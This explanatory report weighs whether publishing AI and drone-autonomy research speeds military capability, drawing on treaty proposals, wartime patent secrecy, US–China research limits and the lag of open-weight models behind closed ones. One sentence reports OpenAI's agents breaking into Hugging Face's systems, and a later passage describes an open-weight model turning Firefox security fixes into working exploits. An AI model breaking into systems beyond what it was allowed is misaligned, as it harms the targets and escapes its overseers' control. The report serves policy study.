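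Some AI researchers think their field should pay more attention to weapons in order to protect itself. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that the gap between civilian and military AI is unusually small. Governments therefore have an incentive to restrict civilian work too, through publication blackouts and limits on researchers' travel. Officials who cannot tell how much a technique matters to national security may restrict too much, to be safe.

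Their answer is to regulate the weapons more precisely. Extra oversight would apply to a military system if machine learning is necessary for it to work and also contributes to decisions about lethal force, even as advice. The Ohio controller would fall outside this test because it does not choose or advise on targets. The researchers also want universities to:

- disclose their military funding;
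- keep civilian and military staff, models and money apart;
- protect students from being drawn into classified work without a clear choice;
- consider review boards like those for biosafety.

Events since then partly support the prediction. The US government has restricted two commercial AI models and asked companies to pause some cryptography research, although neither step was a response to autonomous weapons. The proposed separation would do less than it seems to, because a university that refuses an army's money still can't stop the army from downloading the code it publishes.

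### Proposals for mandatory review

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has proposed much stronger limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. It would also forbid some research, including work on better ways to train general-purpose models and to design AI chips. Governments could not allow anyone to publish or teach the forbidden work.

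They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but argue that limits on computing would fail without it. Historically, better methods have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. If that continued for five years, a model that now takes 10^24 operations would need:

10^24 ÷ 3^5 ≈ 4 × 10^21

That is below the level the treaty would even monitor. A single discovery can also speed up progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, saved about two years of ordinary progress.

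Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examines how governments could check compliance and lists 28 possible methods. Two of them amount to compulsory review:

1. Companies and researchers who are likely to do forbidden work, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and individual experts, would register their plans with an international authority before starting.
2. They would submit their results before publication, and the authority would check that the work was not forbidden, perhaps with automated tools.

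The authority would not judge whether a paper was correct or whether an army could use it. Scher's precedents include American laws that classify nuclear weapon designs by default and let the government keep patent applications secret, as well as the boards that approve experiments on people.

The scope is hard to define. The draft treaty permits "robotics for specific tasks", which would allow the forest controller. But a network that learns to control any robot might also improve general training methods, and the treaty lets a technical body change the definitions later. Scher leaves open what governments should forbid. He acknowledges that the later effects of research are hard to predict and that officials could misuse the system to suppress legitimate work. Even careful officials would slow computer scientists who now share code publicly as they write it.

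Enforcement would be harder still. Scher cites a finding that about half the innovations behind two leading models needed fewer than eight advanced chips to develop, too few for anyone to detect reliably. A secret project would not submit its papers, so Scher would rely mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find it. Reviewing papers would burden universities more than the leading companies, which already leave many of their best methods unpublished. Registering plans and inspecting code would affect those companies more.

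In the United States, requiring approval before publication would also be a prior restraint, and a treaty cannot override the First Amendment. A nuclear case gives the government some support. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published much of the same information.

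## Does publication spread capability? The evidence

A rule against publishing a result is justified only if publication would help someone do harm sooner. Judging such a rule means estimating how many months earlier a particular actor would gain a particular ability if a laboratory published the result, and what defenders and other researchers would lose if the laboratory withheld it. Direct measurements for autonomy research are lacking, so most of the evidence comes from related subjects: wartime patents, scientists with Chinese co-authors, and AI models.

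### A comparison with invented numbers

For one actor and one ability, the cost of publishing is roughly:

expected harm = probability of misuse × months gained × harm per month

The months gained are how much sooner the actor gets the ability because of publication. Publishing is worthwhile if its expected harm is smaller than its benefits, including what defenders learn from it. The figures below are invented to show how the comparison works, and they use money, which is a crude measure of injury or death.

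| | Planning algorithm | Complete swarm controller | Weights of a leading AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of misuse | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| Months gained | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Harm per month | $2m | $5m | $50m |
| **Expected harm** | **$0.2m** | **$6m** | **$180m** |
| **Benefits forgone** | **$5m** | **$8m** | **$160m** |
| Result | Publish | Publish, narrowly | Withhold, narrowly |

The result for the planning algorithm is hard to overturn. Even if misuse were certain, the expected harm would be only $2 million. The time gained would have to reach 25 months to reverse the result, and a skilled group could probably devise a similar algorithm much sooner.

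The swarm controller is a closer case, and the decision depends mostly on how many months publication would save an army. If it saves nine months instead of six, the expected harm is $9 million and the group should withhold the controller. If the army can already download something similar, such as the planning code from Zhejiang University's bamboo forest flights, publication might save it one month, for an expected harm of $1 million.

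Withholding model weights also makes honest users wait. If a comparable open-weight model will appear in four months, researchers and companies lose four months of use, valued here at $40 million a month, or $160 million in total. Halving the wait would halve both this loss and the expected harm from publishing, so it wouldn't change the answer. Someone will almost certainly misuse a powerful model that anyone can download, so the answer depends mainly on the harm per month. If that harm is $40 million instead of $50 million, the total expected harm falls from $180 million to $144 million, which is less than the loss from withholding, so publishing is better. Real estimates of the monthly harm could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

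### When knowledge helps attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication makes little difference to an attacker who could have made the discovery alone or who lacks the skill to use it. It helps most in what they call a "Goldilocks zone" between the two, where an attacker can apply an idea but could not have come up with it.

Defenders benefit from publication if a fix exists and can reach everyone cheaply. Software flaws often meet both conditions, because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Physical systems are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. There is hardly any defence against nuclear weapons, and publishing the design of a uranium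 centrifuge would not improve it.

AI researchers borrowed many of their arguments for openness from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that these arguments carry over, because AI often exploits habits that people cannot easily change, such as recognising a colleague by voice. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their conclusion is based on reasoning and examples rather than data about attacks, and it leaves out the benefits of publication unrelated to security.

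Drone research looks more like the master key case than the software flaw case. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a drone can approach an oil facility from many directions and strike at many points, so it is hard to block. The facility's guards would learn little they could use from a paper on flying drones through forests, so the case for publishing it rests mostly on its civilian uses. A paper about a security flaw in an open autopilot is different, because the project's maintainers can fix the flaw for everyone.

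Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" The comparison above relies on that excuse, since it counts only four months for model weights on the assumption that another developer will release a similar model by then. If every developer reasons this way, each release makes the next one easier to justify. But a laboratory in California cannot decide for one in Beijing, and withholding weights that a competitor is about to release gives only brief protection. Their rule makes most sense where the main developers can agree on a policy.

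### Skills that papers leave out

Much of what engineers know is never published. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied this in nuclear weapons design. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, describes their distinction between explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and copy, and tacit knowledge, which people have not written down and perhaps cannot.

The physicists of the Manhattan Project thought the hard part would be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because he expected the design work there to be too simple. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of them on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated, according to an article on the research in The Independent.

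An American experiment in the 1960s is evidence that publication does spread capability. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to produce a credible design using only unclassified information. They succeeded, but they did not have to build anything, so the experiment did not test most of the skills that the work at Los Alamos had required.

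Scholars of international relations generally assumed that rising states could catch up cheaply by copying, an idea that *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* calls the "advantage of backwardness". Gilli and Gilli (2019), who wrote that paper, argue that weapons have become too complex for this. Imperial Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, but China struggled to upgrade its jet fighters to rival American ones. In War on the Rocks, they use software as an example. At an error rate of 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines, a program of one million lines would contain:

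1,000,000 × 5.9 ÷ 1,000 = 5,900 defects

Modern fighters run on millions of lines, and a copier has to find and fix such problems without the original team's experience.

This argument applies well to a stolen blueprint but less well to an open autopilot. A project like PX4 publishes its corrections along with its code, so people who download it also get years of other people's debugging. They still have to fit the software to a particular aircraft, which takes skill, but far less than developing a fighter does.

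Michael Horowitz, who with Shahryar Pasandideh responded to Gilli and Gilli in *Correspondence* (2019), has put more weight on organisations. In his theory of how military innovations spread, an army needs enough money to adopt a new technology and must be willing to change its training, units and promotions to use it, so two armies could read the same paper and only one of them gain an ability from it. The war in Ukraine fits this theory fairly well, since both armies had the same free autopilots, and production and training mattered more.

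Publication could still be harmful under any of these theories. The need for tacit knowledge and weak organisations both reduce the number of months an actor gains from publication, but they protect least against a product that works as soon as someone downloads it.

### Inventions kept secret in the Second World War

The best evidence on the drawbacks of secrecy comes from the US Patent Office. During World War II it ordered more than 11,000 patent applications, roughly one in 25, to be kept secret. They covered subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. An inventor who disclosed a secret application could go to prison. On 30 November 1945 the government lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once.

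Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden end as a natural experiment. An invention from 1940 might have been secret for five years, while one from mid-1945 had been secret for only a few months. Gross compared how often later patents cited the secret patents and others of the same type and year, then checked whether the gap depended on how long the secrecy had lasted. A citation was treated as a sign that someone had invented something closely related.

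Among firms that did not work for the government's wartime research office, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940. The difference came mainly from citations in patents filed three or four years later, and then faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions rather than a permanent loss of the ideas themselves.

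Secrecy also hurt individual firms. Those with the highest share of secret applications tended to stop patenting in the affected fields. This effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest for small firms without government research contracts. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the chemical company Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 product catalogues, although the gap had disappeared by 1949.

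Secrecy also seems to have worked. Gross traced 1,143 new technical word stems, nearly 100 of them from secret patents. The stems from secret patents jumped in use in other patents and in Google's scanned books only from 1945, when the secrecy orders ended. This is good evidence that the inventions stayed out of print, but not that Germany lacked them, because spying and independent discovery would leave no trace in American books. Censorship and military classification were also in force, so the patent orders were not solely responsible.

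Secrecy would do similar harm to a robotics laboratory today and would probably achieve less. A wartime patent application was a paper file in a government office, whereas the Ohio group shares code with partners in Brazil as it writes it. Gross found no detectable loss of follow-on invention among the research office's own contractors, who could ask permission to show secret inventions to suppliers. This gives some support to sharing a sensitive controller with approved groups instead of keeping it entirely secret. But the contractors also had the government as a customer, which may partly explain the result.

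### What investigations of ties to China cost

Two studies have measured what happened to American scientists when the government began to treat work with China as a risk. They concern limits on collaboration rather than publication, but they quantify a harm that the House committee's counts of joint papers leave out.

In 2018 the National Institutes of Health, which funds most federal medical research, began investigating undisclosed foreign support for researchers, mostly from China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 life scientists who had earlier written papers with colleagues in China to 78,086 whose foreign coauthors were all in other countries. After 2018, the first group's publications in the main medical database fell by 2.1 percent, and citations to those publications fell by 10.1 percent, relative to the second group's.

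The gap between the two groups began to open in 2019, before the pandemic could have affected them differently. Several of the twelve scientists the researchers interviewed said they had become less willing to start projects with China. The drop in citations may overstate the loss to science, since a researcher who loses Chinese co-authors may also lose Chinese readers.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, studied more fields, including engineering and computing. They matched 6,926 scientists who had published at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists who had collaborated only with other countries. After 2018, the first group received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year than the second. By the end of 2021, 92 percent of the first group were still publishing, compared with 95 percent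 of the second. The losses were concentrated in engineering, computing, mathematics and physics.

Many scientists changed topics to protect their funding. Changing topics helped on average, but not for scientists who were early in their careers, of Asian descent or working in the most sensitive fields. A roboticist could belong to all three groups.

Neither study measures how much military knowledge the investigations kept from China. The closest evidence comes from Jia and colleagues, who compared research fields and found that scientific output in both countries grew more slowly in the fields that the investigations had hurt most. Cutting ties may therefore have slowed Chinese research too, but this is only a correlation within the life sciences, and the United States lost output at the same time. The comparison does not suggest that China would lose more than the United States from a similar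 break in robotics.

### Open-weight models in Chinese military research

The best-known case of a foreign army's researchers using an American open-weight model became public in November 2024. Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into a tool called ChatBIT. They intended it to process intelligence and help with operational decisions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company could not withdraw copies people had already downloaded.

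By 2025 the reported cases mostly involved a Chinese model. That October, Reuters described papers, patents and procurement notices that mentioned DeepSeek, whose weights are public:

- Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which would take human planners 48 hours.
- Beihang University filed a patent on using DeepSeek to improve how drone swarms make decisions against small, low-flying aircraft.
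- The state arms company Norinco had presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek.

These documents are good evidence that military researchers try whatever open models they can get, but much weaker evidence of capability, because a patent or a sales presentation does not show that a system works in the field. A system that assesses 10,000 scenarios quickly may also assess them badly.

The change from Llama to DeepSeek gives some indication of how much time Llama's publication saved Chinese military researchers. DeepSeek released its best-known model in January 2025, less than two years after the first Llama. If Meta had never published Llama, the researchers would probably have waited for a domestic model, so the delay would have been at most a couple of years. It might have been longer if DeepSeek's engineers learned much from Llama and other published American work. Now that strong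 Chinese models are available for download, withholding an average American model would hardly delay those researchers.

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that the debate about weights misses the larger military risk, which is that companies train commercial models on personal data that armies can use for surveillance and to choose targets. They consider limits on publishing weights an unsubstantiated security measure, partly because attackers can extract training data and copy a model's behaviour through ordinary questions. They are right that withholding weights does not stop an army from using a commercial service. But a provider can detect and block someone who sends millions of questions, which it cannot do once that person has the weights. Closed models have also stayed measurably ahead of open ones, which suggests that copying them is not easy.

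### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models is the closest thing to a direct measurement of how many months sooner publication would spread a capability. If a developer published its best model today, people who rely on open weights would get that level of ability earlier by about the length of the lag.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on a general index, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. No open model had beaten Kimi by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best closed model on that date scored 368.

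Others have used different tests. The research group Epoch AI collects its estimates of general and cyber abilities in *Open-weight models*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, tests models on hacking tasks and simulated networks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks the models can handle, and *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

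| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open model | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6–7 months |
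| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The estimates range from three to ten months partly because the methods differ. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, which may be why open models look worse on private ones. The lag also seems longer for hacking, the ability that worries governments most, although AISI found that it had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. The true gap between the best laboratories and everyone else is therefore probably larger.

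AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar models without safeguards. Open weights can help defenders too. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic quoted in the article replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Shevlane and Dafoe describe this difficulty of spreading a fix, which makes a few months of warning more useful to a software company than to a hospital.

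These figures are a poor guide to autonomy because the benchmarks mostly test language, code and reasoning rather than physical skills such as flying between trees. The test closest to the physical world in Epoch AI's collection consists of questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and open models trailed by about seven months on it. Small control networks may have no comparable lag, because a university can train one without thousands of chips.

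### From a paper to a working system

A paper, working code and trained weights each save people who want to copy the work a different kind of effort. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that a new idea mainly helps skilled groups that were already close to finding it themselves. Code helps people with less skill, since an expert could often rebuild it from the paper. Weights help those who cannot afford to train the model.

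Someone with only the Ohio group's paper would need to write the planner, connect it to the state estimator, and work out which settings make ten quadrotors crash. If they also had the code and flight logs, they would mostly have to adapt the system to their own aircraft.

Released weights also reduce the skill needed to do something new. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, point out that people can adapt a large released model with little data and ordinary hardware, so controls on advanced chips do little to stop them. In a small experiment, they tried to train a language model that would resist harmful adaptation. The model could still learn to identify people's professions but largely failed to learn to identify their gender, the use they wanted to block. The model was tiny by current standards, and a determined user with enough data and computing power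 could still train a different one from scratch.

AI coding agents, which write and test programs with little supervision, may be making it less useful to withhold code. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Until recently, this would have taken an expert.

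Firefox is an easier case than a drone in one respect, because an agent can run an attack on a computer, see whether it works and try again thousands of times. It can do the same with a planning algorithm in a simulator, so a published description of the Ohio group's planner may soon be nearly as useful as the code. But a simulator does not fully reproduce a worn motor or a gust between two trees. Even the Zurich racing team needed recordings from real flights to make its simulation accurate enough.

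Publishing code saves a copier less time if an agent could have rebuilt it from the paper in a week. Publishing the paper becomes riskier, because agents let more people use it. A laboratory that releases its method but keeps its code, as the Zurich team did in 2023, therefore gets less protection each year. For flying machines, the flight logs and failed settings may now be more important to withhold than the program.
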